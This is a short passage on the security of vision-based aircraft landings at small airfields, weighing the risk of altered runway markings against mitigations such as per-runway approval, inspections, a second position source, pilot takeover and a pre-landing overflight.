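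A small airfield also has fewer flights, so an attack there would affect fewer people and might interest fewer attackers. But an altered marking could remain for longer, and there may be no earlier aircraft to report it. An authority could approve vision-based landings one runway at a time and, at small airfields, require a recent inspection, a second source for the aircraft's sideways position, or a pilot who can see the runway and take over. An aircraft without a pilot could first fly over the runway and compare it with stored images, although this would use extra fuel and would miss a light that came on afterwards.
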